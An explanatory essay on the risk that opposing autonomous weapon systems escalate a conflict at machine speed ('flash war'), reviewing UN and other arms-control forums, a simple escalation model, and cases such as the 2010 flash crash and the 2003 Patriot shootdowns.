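# Machine-speed escalation between opposing military AI systems: how arms-control forums have treated it

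## The weapons, the forums and the terms they use

Machine-speed escalation is the possibility that two opposing military systems react to each other so fast that a fight starts or grows before anyone on either side can step in. Writers often call the result a "flash war", after the "flash crash", a sudden plunge in financial market prices that automated trading makes worse.

In a hypothetical case, two states dispute a strait. State A has an automated air-defence battery on the shore, and State B flies patrol drones just outside A's airspace. A drone drifts close enough for the battery's radar to lock on to it. B's engineers have programmed the drones to respond to a radar lock by jamming the radar and scattering. A's engineers have programmed the battery to treat jamming and scattering as the start of an attack, so it fires and brings down two drones. B also has loitering munitions in the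 air (small aircraft that circle until a target appears and then dive on it). B's commanders have set these to hit any radar that has just guided a missile, so they hit the battery's radar. Further down the coast, A's anti-ship battery loses its link to the air-defence battery. Its software treats the lost link as a sign of invasion, and it fires at B's ships. Perhaps a minute has passed, all the equipment has worked as designed, and nobody in either capital has decided to fight.

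### Autonomous weapons and decision-support software

The batteries and loitering munitions in that story are autonomous weapon systems. The most widely used definition is the one favoured by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. Its sensors detect signals such as heat, movement or a radar signature, and it applies force when the reading matches a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where.

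This class is broader than the phrase "killer robot" suggests, and includes weapons that don't use artificial intelligence, such as landmines. It also includes the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, and the systems on some armoured vehicles that shoot down approaching rockets. It excludes a drone that flies itself but waits for a pilot to pick the target. Militaries already use these weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, and in places without civilians. Many are fixed in place, and the ICRC says that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. It also warns that militaries are loosening these limits.

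States have never fully agreed on how to define autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a yearbook chapter by two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that Russia and Türkiye want an agreed definition before any discussion of rules, while most other states would accept a working description. States also disagree about the word "lethal". UN papers usually refer to "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, but a majority of states in the Geneva talks would drop the adjective, since a weapon that destroys a radar raises many of the same problems whether or not anyone dies. By December 2025, the expert group that runs those talks had provisionally agreed on wording that describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025),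 on the understanding that no part of the text was final until all of it was agreed.

AI decision-support systems are a separate category. They analyse intelligence, suggest targets or recommend plans to a commander, but do not themselves apply force. The best-known examples are Lavender and The Gospel, which journalists have reported the Israeli military using to draw up lists of suspected targets in Gaza. The distinction between the two categories is important legally, and the ICRC leaves decision-support software out of its paper. It matters less for escalation, because a program can escalate a crisis by warning a general that the other side is about to attack.

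### Escalation and machine speed

Escalation means a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is "unintended" when no responsible leader chose it. Much escalation is deliberate and doesn't require automation, as when a state decides to bomb a second city.

Machine speed means action and reaction faster than a person can assess and approve. How fast that is depends on what the person has to assess. Ten minutes may be enough to check that a blip on a screen is a warship, but it is probably not enough to reach a minister, let alone to telephone the other capital and ask whether jamming was deliberate.

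Requiring a human to approve each strike may not prevent escalation, because meaningful approval takes time. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian news report built around campaign groups' warnings, describes how automated operations leave less time to verify information, so that operators can slide into confirming whatever the computer recommends. This is a warning rather than a measured effect, and it concerns the legality of attacks, but the same time pressure applies to judgments about escalation. An officer with eight seconds to decide has no time to consider either the law or the enemy's likely reaction.

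The other reason is that the officer approves only one strike, which would be true even if he were careful and had a decent amount of time. In the strait, the officer who cleared the shot at the two drones could have been right about everything on his screen, and B's officer could have been right to clear the reply, but neither had to approve the exchange as a whole. Nominal approval divides a sequence into steps that each look reasonable, and if the steps follow one another at machine speed, nobody senior has time to consider them together.

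### The forums

The **Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons** (CCW) is a treaty adopted on 10 October 1980 and in force since 1983, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). It now has 128 parties. The convention contains general provisions, and its five protocols contain the bans and restrictions on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. None of the five is about autonomous weapons. Any party may propose another protocol, and the parties review the convention and its protocols every five years, as UNODA explains. A protocol is legally binding only on the states that join it, and many parties skip some. In July 2023, when the convention had 126 parties, 119 belonged to the first protocol and 97 to the fifth. The parties decide by consensus,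 so any single country can block an agreement, as Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes.

At the end of 2016 the CCW's parties set up the **Group of Governmental Experts** (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of government delegations. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Alexander Blanchard and Netta Goussac of SIPRI (2025), is the fullest recent history of the talks and notes that states outside the treaty, international organisations and non-governmental groups may also attend. The GGE works by consensus and cannot make law. It reports to the parties, who decide what to do with the report. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. According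 to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told delegates that the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that in November the CCW's Seventh Review Conference gave the group another two years, with the legal form still undecided.

The **UN General Assembly** includes all 193 UN members and decides by vote, so no state has a veto. Its remit covers international peace and security in general. Disarmament drafts go first to its **First Committee**, which has the same members, and those it approves go to the full Assembly for a second vote. The two tallies can differ quite a bit. In 2023 the committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The Assembly adopted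 it that December by 152 to 4 with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). News reports tend to treat the two stages as one. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026), for instance, has 163 states adopting a resolution at the Assembly in October 2026, but that vote was the First Committee's. Under the UN Charter, Assembly resolutions on disarmament are non-binding recommendations. The Assembly can use them to ask the Secretary-General for a report, convene consultations, and record how many states support a proposal.

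The **Conference on Disarmament** in Geneva is much smaller, with 65 members, including the nuclear powers. It too works by consensus. It negotiates treaties, which then bind the states that join them. UNODA credits the Conference and its predecessors with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on biological and chemical weapons and, most recently, the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty. In a 2022 decision, the members acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations. The decision is reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026). The prevention of nuclear war is a standing agenda item, so escalation formally fits the Conference's agenda fairly well.

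**REAIM**, the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, takes place outside the UN. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in 2023. Seoul followed in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, and another is due in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Governments attend alongside companies, academics and civil society. The hosts choose whom to invite, and they did not invite Russia in 2023 or 2024. Each government decides whether to endorse the summit's document, which is not put to a vote and has no legal force. Palayer and Bruun count 63 endorsing countries at Seoul. China, India and Israel took part in that summit but did not endorse its document. REAIM covers military AI in general, including decision-support software, which is outside the GGE's scope.

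The United States launched the **Political Declaration** on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. The declaration is a statement of principles without legal force, meant to get like-minded militaries to adopt similar practices at home. Only endorsing states may join the follow-up meetings, where working groups deal with testing, training and oversight.

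The main texts and decisions, in order of date:

| Date | Forum | Text or decision | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | CCW | The convention | Treaty, binding on its parties |
| 2019 | GGE | Eleven guiding principles | Consensus document, non-binding |
| February 2023 | REAIM, The Hague | Call to Action | Non-binding |
| February 2023, revised November | US-led group | Political Declaration | Non-binding |
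| July 2023 | Conference on Disarmament | CD/2334, on military AI | Proposal by one member, Pakistan |
| December 2023 | General Assembly | Resolution 78/241, autonomous weapons | Recommendation |
| September 2024 | REAIM, Seoul | Blueprint for Action | Non-binding |
| 2 December 2024 | General Assembly | Resolution 79/62, autonomous weapons | Recommendation |
| 24 December 2024 | General Assembly | Resolution 79/239, military AI | Recommendation |
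| 1 December 2025 | General Assembly | Resolution 80/57, autonomous weapons, and a separate one on military AI | Recommendations |
| 2026 | REAIM, A Coruña | Third summit | Non-binding |
| 4 September 2026 | GGE | Final report, with elements of an instrument | Consensus report, legal form left open |
| October 2026 | First Committee | Draft resolution calling for negotiations | Draft for the Assembly |
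| November 2026 | CCW | New GGE mandate for 2027 and 2028 | Consensus decision |

### Why a forum's purpose matters

The CCW is the only treaty in that table. Blanchard and Goussac describe it as applying two general rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, to specific weapons. One rule forbids indiscriminate attacks and the other forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The other IHL rules that the GGE discusses are also general. They require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions.

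These questions all concern an attack. The shots in the strait mostly raise no problem under them, because the targets were drones, a radar and warships, with no civilians in sight. A conscientious military lawyer might have approved every shot, and A and B would still be at war. Escalation concerns relations between states, including what each government believes about the other's intentions and whether either can stop, which IHL does little to regulate. The UN Charter governs whether a state may resort to force in the first place, and states have traditionally relied on diplomacy, hotlines and arms control to keep crises under control.

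Blanchard and Goussac write that most states regard the security aspects of autonomous weapons as outside the GGE's remit. Their confidential interviews with officials from every UN regional group put them in a good position to know, but they give no count and do not name the states. If they are right, one would expect the Geneva texts to contain little about escalation and the New York texts to contain more.

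That expectation could easily be wrong, because a forum's remit can be stretched. States have raised algorithmic bias in the GGE, and the ICRC, which argues almost entirely from IHL, lists conflict escalation among its concerns about these weapons. A broad remit also doesn't guarantee that a forum has considered escalation between opposing systems, since a resolution can contain the word "escalation" when its drafters were thinking of one weapon that malfunctions and hits the wrong ship. For each forum, the question is therefore whether its members treated the interaction of opposing systems as a separate problem or as part of the problem of a single system failing.

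## How an interaction effect differs from the failure of one system

A simple test for telling the two problems apart is whether the harm could still have occurred if every system involved had done what its designers specified. If a battery shoots down an airliner because its software mistook the airliner for a missile, the harm fails this test, since a battery that met its specification would have held its fire. The harm in the strait could still have occurred, because all the equipment there worked as designed.

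The test's reference to a specification matters because people often define failure by what somebody intended. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for a Washington think tank, Scharre (2016) says an autonomous system fails when it stops behaving as its human operator intends. By that definition the fight in the strait is also a failure, since neither side's commanders intended a war. Scharre still distinguishes interaction effects, but as one cause of failure, listing unanticipated interactions between adversaries' systems alongside hacking and false data. If a diplomatic text uses only the word "failure", a reader can't tell whether its drafters had interaction in mind.

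### Four causes of harm

If the answer to the test is no, the cause is a malfunction. If it is yes, the cause may be misuse, deception by an adversary, or mutual reaction. It is usually possible to tell which by checking whether the crew used the system outside the conditions it was meant for and whether somebody fed it false signals. If neither happened, the cause is mutual reaction.

| Cause | Example in the strait | Did the systems meet their specifications? | What would help |
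|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A's battery takes an airliner for a missile and fires | No | Testing and repair by A |
| Misuse | A's crew leaves the battery on automatic fire while airliners pass overhead | Yes, but the crew ignored the limits on its use | Training and supervision by A |
| Deception | Someone transmits a fake missile signature and A's battery fires at it | Yes | Better sensors and cross-checks by A |
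| Mutual reaction | The lock, the jamming, the missiles and the strike on the radar | Yes | A change in how A's system, B's system or both respond |

State A can address most of what the first three rows describe on its own. The last row depends partly on State B's equipment, which A doesn't own and probably can't inspect.

In an interaction effect, each side's response is a new trigger for the other side's system. The resulting harm is not necessarily greater than when one system fails alone. Scharre's worst case for a single weapon is that it keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and if every weapon of that type has the same flaw, they may all do so at once. That could be much worse than a brief exchange between two patrols.

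### A model of two systems

This example uses invented numbers and measures the level of force as a single quantity, such as missiles per salvo. Side A's system responds with *a* times B's last level, and side B's system responds with *b* times A's last level. Both multipliers are 1.2, so each side replies with a fifth more force than it received. A designer could easily think this reasonable, on the theory that a slightly stronger reply deters.

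A's engineers try their system on a test range against a simulated enemy that always attacks at level 10. The system responds at level 12 every time. B's engineers run the same trial with their own system and get the same result. Because the simulated enemy never changes its attack, each system's response settles immediately at level 12.

Real opponents react to each other. If B opens at level 1, A answers at 1.2 and B replies at 1.44, which completes one round trip. Each round trip multiplies the level by *ab*, here 1.44, so after *n* round trips the level is (*ab*)ⁿ times the start. It reaches about 79 times the start after 12 round trips and passes 100 times on the 13th. If a round trip takes two seconds, passing 100 times the start takes 26 seconds.

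If B's engineers lower their multiplier to 0.8 and A's system stays the same, the product falls to 0.96 and the exchange dies out.

| Round trips | Seconds elapsed | Level with *a* = 1.2, *b* = 1.2 | Level with *a* = 1.2, *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.2 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 20 | 38 | 0.66 |
| 13 | 26 | 114 | 0.59 |

A's system is identical in both columns. A's engineers could not have learned which column they were in by testing only that system, however thoroughly, so certifying one system doesn't certify the pair.

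The table also shows that B stopped the spiral without A's help or knowledge. One side's restraint can be enough if B keeps its multiplier below 1/*a*. Against an A that answers at 1.2, B has to stay below about 0.83, which requires only modest restraint. Against an A that answers threefold, B would have to reply with less than a third of what it received, and its commanders might struggle to defend that policy while under missile attack.

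The exchange would grow at any speed, but machine speed takes away the chance to stop it. Two foreign ministries with the same multipliers, each taking a day to reply, would take 26 days to pass 100 times the starting level, and a minister could decide to stop on any of those days.

Two booksellers once accidentally ran something very like this model. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) describes how Michael Eisen, a biologist, found an out-of-print book about flies on sale for more than $1 million. The two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, had tied their prices to each other. According to Eisen's observations, as quoted by Adweek, profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Together, these changes raised the price by roughly 27 percent a day. It reached $23,698,655.93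 before profnath noticed.

Shops routinely undercut rivals by a fraction of a percent, and profnath's multiplier was below 1. It would have had to be below 0.79 to stop the climb. The case is also a reason not to blame everything on speed. At 27 percent a day, a $100 book needs about 52 days to reach that price, so there was probably plenty of time to step in, but apparently nobody was looking.

### Richardson's equations and the model's limits

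The model's ancestor is a pair of equations for arms races that the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson developed before the Second World War. With *x* and *y* for the armaments of two countries, they are:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, *α* and *β* measure how much the burden of its own arms restrains it, and *g* and *h* stand for grievances that exist regardless of arms levels. The arms levels settle if *kl* is smaller than *αβ* and keep growing if it is larger. This is the same condition as in the two-system model. With *y* fixed and the grievance left out, *x* settles at *k*/*α* times *y*, so *k*/*α* corresponds to *a*. Likewise, *l*/*β* corresponds to *b*, so *kl* < *αβ* is equivalent to *ab* < 1. Richardson was concerned with budgets that change over years, but the algebra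 works for any time scale.

The two-system model leaves out most of what happens in a war. It treats force as a single number, but magazines run out, and few batteries could fire at 114 times their opening rate. Real systems also tend to have thresholds. The shore battery in the strait did nothing until the drones began to jam it, and then it fired. A side may want to disarm its opponent rather than match it. Either side may misread what the other did, and the multipliers could fall or climb as the stakes rise. The model also leaves out people, who could surrender or telephone the other side.

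Despite these omissions, the proof still shows that two designs that are each stable on the test range can be unstable together. Whether any real pair of weapons would behave this way depends on values that militaries have strong reasons to keep secret. Showing that such spirals are likely would require a separate argument.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices, already down more than 4 percent, fell another 5 or 6 percent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The commissions themselves expressed no view on its findings. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) printed an edited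 version of the report's summary, which gives the sequence almost second by second.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. It used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts, using a mixture of manual trading and more cautious programs, had taken the company over five hours.

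High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long, were probably among the first buyers. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. Their trading raised the volume, and the fund's program sold faster because it was tied to volume. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, largely by passing the same ones back and forth, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped 1.7 percent in roughly that time, and outstanding offers to buy fell to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

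At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in E-Minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME Group owns the exchange and has an interest in praising its safeguard, but the staff report supports its account. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose, so the program alone evidently wasn't enough to make the market fall.

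By the staff's account, the crash meets the test for an interaction effect. The fund's program ran as configured, and the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, as they usually did. The staff themselves partly blamed "the interaction between automated execution programs and algorithmic trading strategies".

Possible misuse and deception complicate this account. On a day when the market was already unsettled, the fund chose a program that ignored prices, which is at least close to misuse. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader named Sarao with manipulating the market through trading algorithms, and Scharre quotes a senior CFTC official who held him "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that contributed to the crash. Yadav (2020), in a law-review article, thinks commentators are right to doubt that such a small player could have caused the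 crash alone. Most likely, a big sale and perhaps some deception set off the crash, and the programs' reactions to one another made it so fast.

The second half of the crash gets less attention. At about 2:45, as E-Mini prices plunged, many firms' software stopped trading in individual shares, as designed, so that people could check what was happening. Each firm's pause was prudent, but so many firms withdrew at once that hardly anyone was left to trade with, and some shares changed hands at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The five-second halt had applied to everyone in the E-Mini market, whereas these firms each stopped separately while others kept trading. A safeguard that is sensible for one participant may therefore do harm when many participants have it.

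The Government Office for Science's *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2012), a British review that drew on over 150 academics and experts, found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had made markets more volatile. It concluded, however, that feedback loops can cause serious instability in specific circumstances, "even in the presence of well-intentioned management and control processes". Markets differ from war mainly in having an exchange that can halt trading; as Scharre points out, war has no arbiter who can call a time-out.

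### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. According to the British accident summary quoted by The Register (2004), a battery destroyed a British Tornado early on 23 March after misidentifying it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The electronic system that should have marked the Tornado as friendly had failed, and the American operator accepted the computer's identification and approved the shot. On 2 April another battery falsely detected a ballistic missile. Its operator, who did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic-fire mode, set it to "ready", and it launched a missile that hit a US Navy F/A-18.

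These were single-system failures, and Iraqi systems played no part in either. If the identification equipment had worked, the Tornado would have landed safely. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted that US Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder and found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The F/A-18 was lost because of a malfunction (the false track) combined with something like misuse.

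The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also criticized the Patriot's design. The system operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, and its crews had learned to trust the software. But in Iraq they faced nine ballistic missiles that needed shooting down, amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Even a Patriot in perfect working order was therefore poorly suited to that war. This was still a problem with one side's system and its surroundings, and the United States could correct it alone.

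The board also counted a third incident. The day after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the radar for an enemy site and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. This sequence closely resembles the opening of the fight in the strait, but the F-16 had a human pilot, the exchange ended after one reply, and both sides belonged to the same coalition.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

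On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles, after its satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a first strike would involve more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction, although his orders were to report an attack. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

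Petrov's diagnosis also fits this section's definition of a single-system failure. A warning system that met its specification would not have reported missiles, and no American system was reacting to anything. Scharre still has some reason to discuss the case under the risks of competition. Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide. They could have used the hotline to Washington, but the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one.

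The false alarm shows why what starts a fight should be considered separately from what makes it grow. If Moscow had launched in response to the alarm, a malfunction would have caused the first strike, but the American reply and everything after it would have come from each side reacting to the other. In the two-system model, the product *ab* is the same whether the opening level comes from a decision, a glitch or a trick. Better sensors make the opening move rarer but don't change the multipliers.

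### A spoofed sensor and two friendly swarms

Suppose a third state wants A and B to fight, and transmits a signal near A's battery that imitates an incoming missile. The battery fires in B's direction. Its sensor met its specification, because the signal matched the profile, so the test returns a yes, but deception still caused the shot. The third state chose the effect, and A can reduce the risk by checking the radar against another kind of sensor. If B's systems then respond and A's respond to them, the fight becomes a mutual reaction, however it began.

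The boundary is harder to draw when the trick exploits a response that the victim would give to a genuine signal. Scharre calls this "behavioral hacking". If B's commanders know that A's battery fires at anything that scatters, and they scatter cheap decoys to empty its magazine, they are deceiving A. If B's drones scatter only because their engineers thought scattering was safe, the two systems are simply reacting to each other. A's battery would record the same events in both cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to find out what B's people knew and wanted, which is likely to be difficult during a crisis.

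Two swarms on the same side raise a different difficulty. A might send up two drone swarms from different manufacturers, one programmed to treat any unidentified craft that closes in fast as an attacker, and the other to close in on and identify anything that locks on to it. If the swarms meet and destroy each other, both have met their specifications, so this is an interaction effect under the test.

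It is a much easier problem, though, because A owns both swarms and can fly them together before a war, read both sets of code and ground either one. An instruction for militaries to test how their systems interact may refer to this sort of accident, and a military could comply with it fully without learning anything about its opponent. It therefore matters for arms control whether a text specifies interaction between opposing systems or refers only to interaction in general.

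### Is every interaction effect a design failure?

One could object that "interaction effect" is a mistaken category. Weapons are built for use against opponents who react, so a specification that ignores those reactions is a bad one, just as a bridge design that ignores wind is a bad design. On this view, the systems in the strait were flawed from the design stage, and the term "interaction effect" makes poor engineering sound more excusable.

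This argument has some merit. A's engineers knew that any opponent would respond in some way, and they could have capped the battery's reply, built in a delay, or chosen a lower multiplier. Designing software to treat a lost data link as a sign of invasion would be reckless against almost any opponent, and it would be odd to excuse the designers because B's drones were also involved.

Unlike the wind on a bridge, an opponent can deliberately hide or change how it responds. Scharre observes that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, and that an opponent who can predict a system's behaviour can exploit it. So B has good reason to hide how its systems respond, and to alter them if A finds out. A software update could change *b* overnight and make A's earlier tests worthless. A also can't solve the problem by designing for the worst case, because whatever positive value it picks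 for *a*, an opponent with a multiplier above 1/*a* will produce a spiral. Only *a* = 0 is safe against every opponent, but a battery with that setting would provide no defence because it would never answer an attack.

Engineers struggle to foresee interactions even when nobody is hiding anything. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Much of the damaging sequence took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve. Scharre uses the case to explain the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly are bound to have accidents eventually. Parts did break at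 Three Mile Island, so it isn't a pure interaction effect. But everyone there wanted the plant to run safely and could look at the drawings, while opposing militaries lack both a shared goal and access to each other's designs.

The objection is therefore right that A's designers may well deserve blame for the war in the strait, but it is wrong about method. They could not have found the fault by examining A's system, because it lay in the combination of the two systems, which no one had the job of designing.

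### Three questions for a forum's text

These distinctions yield three questions to put to any resolution, declaration or report.

1. **Does it name escalation?** General phrases such as "unintended consequences" are too vague to count, since they could refer to civilian deaths or to a crashed drone.
2. **Does it name interaction between opposing systems as a cause?** A warning that attributes escalation only to malfunction, bias or hacking doesn't count, and neither does a reference to systems "interacting" that could mean one military's own equipment.
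3. **Does it contain a measure aimed at that cause?** The measure has to affect how the two sides' systems respond to each other. An agreed way for opposing commanders to halt an exchange would count, and so would a promise by one state to limit its automatic replies to another state's systems.

The third question needs care because a rule written for another purpose can help by accident. If a state limits how long a weapon may operate, or requires a person to supervise it, the rule may also cut short an exchange with an enemy's weapon. Such a rule deserves some credit, but it doesn't show that the drafters considered the enemy's weapon. They may have been thinking only of civilians and set a limit far too loose to stop a spiral that takes 26 seconds.

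## The argument that opposing systems could start a "flash war"

The two-system model shows only that a spiral is possible. Whether real armed forces are at risk of one also depends on how militaries compete, how much they can learn about each other's weapons, and what leaders do after a clash. Much of the argument that they are at risk comes from a small group of researchers in Washington and Germany. They cite one another and sometimes write together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

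### Where the idea and the term came from

The idea predates the term "flash war". Frank Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, credits the physicist Jürgen Altmann with first describing how growing autonomy could set off rapid action and reaction between opponents. Altmann described this in a 2004 article on the military uses of nanotechnology, six years before the flash crash provided a market comparison. In a passage reproduced in the notes to *Stepping back from the brink*, he wrote that autonomous weapons would create "strong pressures for fast attack if both opponents have got them".

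The term "flash war" was in print by April 2015, when the American defence news site Defense One published Alexander Velez-Green's essay *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* as diplomats gathered in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Velez-Green recounted the stories of the overpriced fly book, Petrov's false alarm and the flash crash, then warned that autonomous weapons could start a "flash war". He introduced the phrase as if readers wouldn't know it, so it was probably fairly new, though somebody may have used it earlier.

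The idea was evidently circulating at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where Scharre worked. Velez-Green was a research intern there, in a programme that Scharre was running by the following year. That same month, Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) wrote in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, a primer for the Geneva delegates, that these weapons raise "important questions about strategic stability". Strategic stability means, roughly, that no rival has a strong reason to strike first.

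Scharre himself used "flash war" in the conclusion of his 2016 study of operational risk and as the title of a part of his book *Army of None* (2018). In a magazine article that CNAS (2018) excerpted, he wrote that a flash war would be far worse than a flash crash. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, used the term in the headline of *Flash Wars* at around the same time. The futurist Jamais Cascio used a rival phrase, "high-frequency military AI", in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), but it seems not to have caught on.

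People have used the term "flash war" loosely from the beginning. Scharre wrote that a flash war could come from "unexpected interactions between autonomous systems or hacking", so a delegate who uses the term could mean either sabotage or systems reacting to each other.

### The five claims

The best-known academic version is by Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Two years later the political scientist Michael Horowitz published *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article on what these weapons would do to deterrence and arms races. He concentrated on two of their features, faster operations and reduced human control, and stressed how uncertain everyone is about what the technology can do and how opponents would perceive it. Taken together with Scharre's work, the argument comes to five claims:

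1. Competition pushes militaries to hand decisions to machines.
2. Opponents cannot test their systems against each other.
3. The systems' reactions can amplify one another.
4. People and automatic brakes may act too late.
5. Leaders may take the resulting clash for a deliberate attack.

An accidental skirmish needs everything on this list except the claim about leaders. A new war needs that one too.

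Altmann and Sauer restrict the argument to opponents who both have autonomous weapons. They write that the mechanisms "would not take effect" if only one side has such weapons. This excludes many possible wars, such as a major power's campaign against a militia armed with rifles, but still includes wars between major powers, which would be the worst.

### Would commanders give up control?

Speed is the main reason to think opposing systems could start a "flash war". According to CNAS's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015), the need for speed had already led at least 30 countries to deploy defences that can fire on their own while a person supervises. Slides by Scharre (2018) quote General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking officer in the US military, on the appeal of machines dealing with machines in space and cyberspace, "where speed is of the essence".

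Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said in March 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, except for things that happen faster than a person can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer, who quote him, take this to mean that full delegation is inevitable. That overstates his position, since he also said that the Pentagon hadn't fully worked the problem out.

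Generals have good reasons to resist weapons that might start a war without orders. Armies depend on obedience, and such a weapon endangers the side that owns it. Even Scharre, who did much to popularise the idea of a flash war, doubts that militaries need fully autonomous weapons for attack. He argues that jamming rarely cuts off all communication, so a person in a nearby vehicle could approve strikes over a short-range link that resists jamming.

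CNA, an American research organisation that works for the US Navy, argues more broadly in *AI and Autonomy in War* that common fears about autonomy do not match the technology or ignore the larger process of planning and approval within which militaries use weapons. It concludes that the real risk behind these fears is low. But it expresses risk in terms of outcomes such as civilian casualties and friendly fire, and a flash war could begin without either.

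The better reply to the generals' objection is that militaries hand over control through small exceptions that each look sensible, as they did with missile defence. Scharre compares missile defence to fast chess. When he wrote, he thought a person and a computer together still played better than a computer alone, except when there were only 30 to 60 seconds per move, because the person then adds nothing and may introduce mistakes.

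He also suggests that it might be warranted to let an uncrewed vehicle use limited force in self-defence if it loses contact with its controllers. If both sides adopted this policy and then jammed each other, as they very likely would at the start of a fight, machines on both sides would be deciding when to shoot, just when a person's judgment would be most valuable.

Some attack weapons are also exceptions. Sauer describes Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that finds radars and dives into them with no human supervision. If one side had Harpies and the other had an automatic air-defence battery, they would have most of the equipment in the hypothetical strait scenario.

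States also differ in their willingness to take risks. Scharre points out that a state facing a threat to its existence may logically accept more operational risk than a secure one, and that some governments take risks on purpose to frighten an opponent. The claim about competition is strong for missile defence and for hunting enemy radars, because militaries have already delegated these tasks to machines, but it is a forecast for most other kinds of attack.

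### Learning how the other side's weapons respond

Altmann and Sauer say that adversaries could not test or train beforehand for the interaction of their swarms, and that nobody could work out all the possible outcomes. Both statements are also true of older forces such as cavalry. Militaries have always fielded weapons without rehearsing against the real enemy, and they make up for it by spying, examining wreckage, and flying close to a border to see which radars come on. They can also simulate thousands of exchanges against a range of imagined opponents. A's engineers only need to know whether their settings cause trouble against any opponent they might plausibly meet, which is much easier than predicting every outcome.

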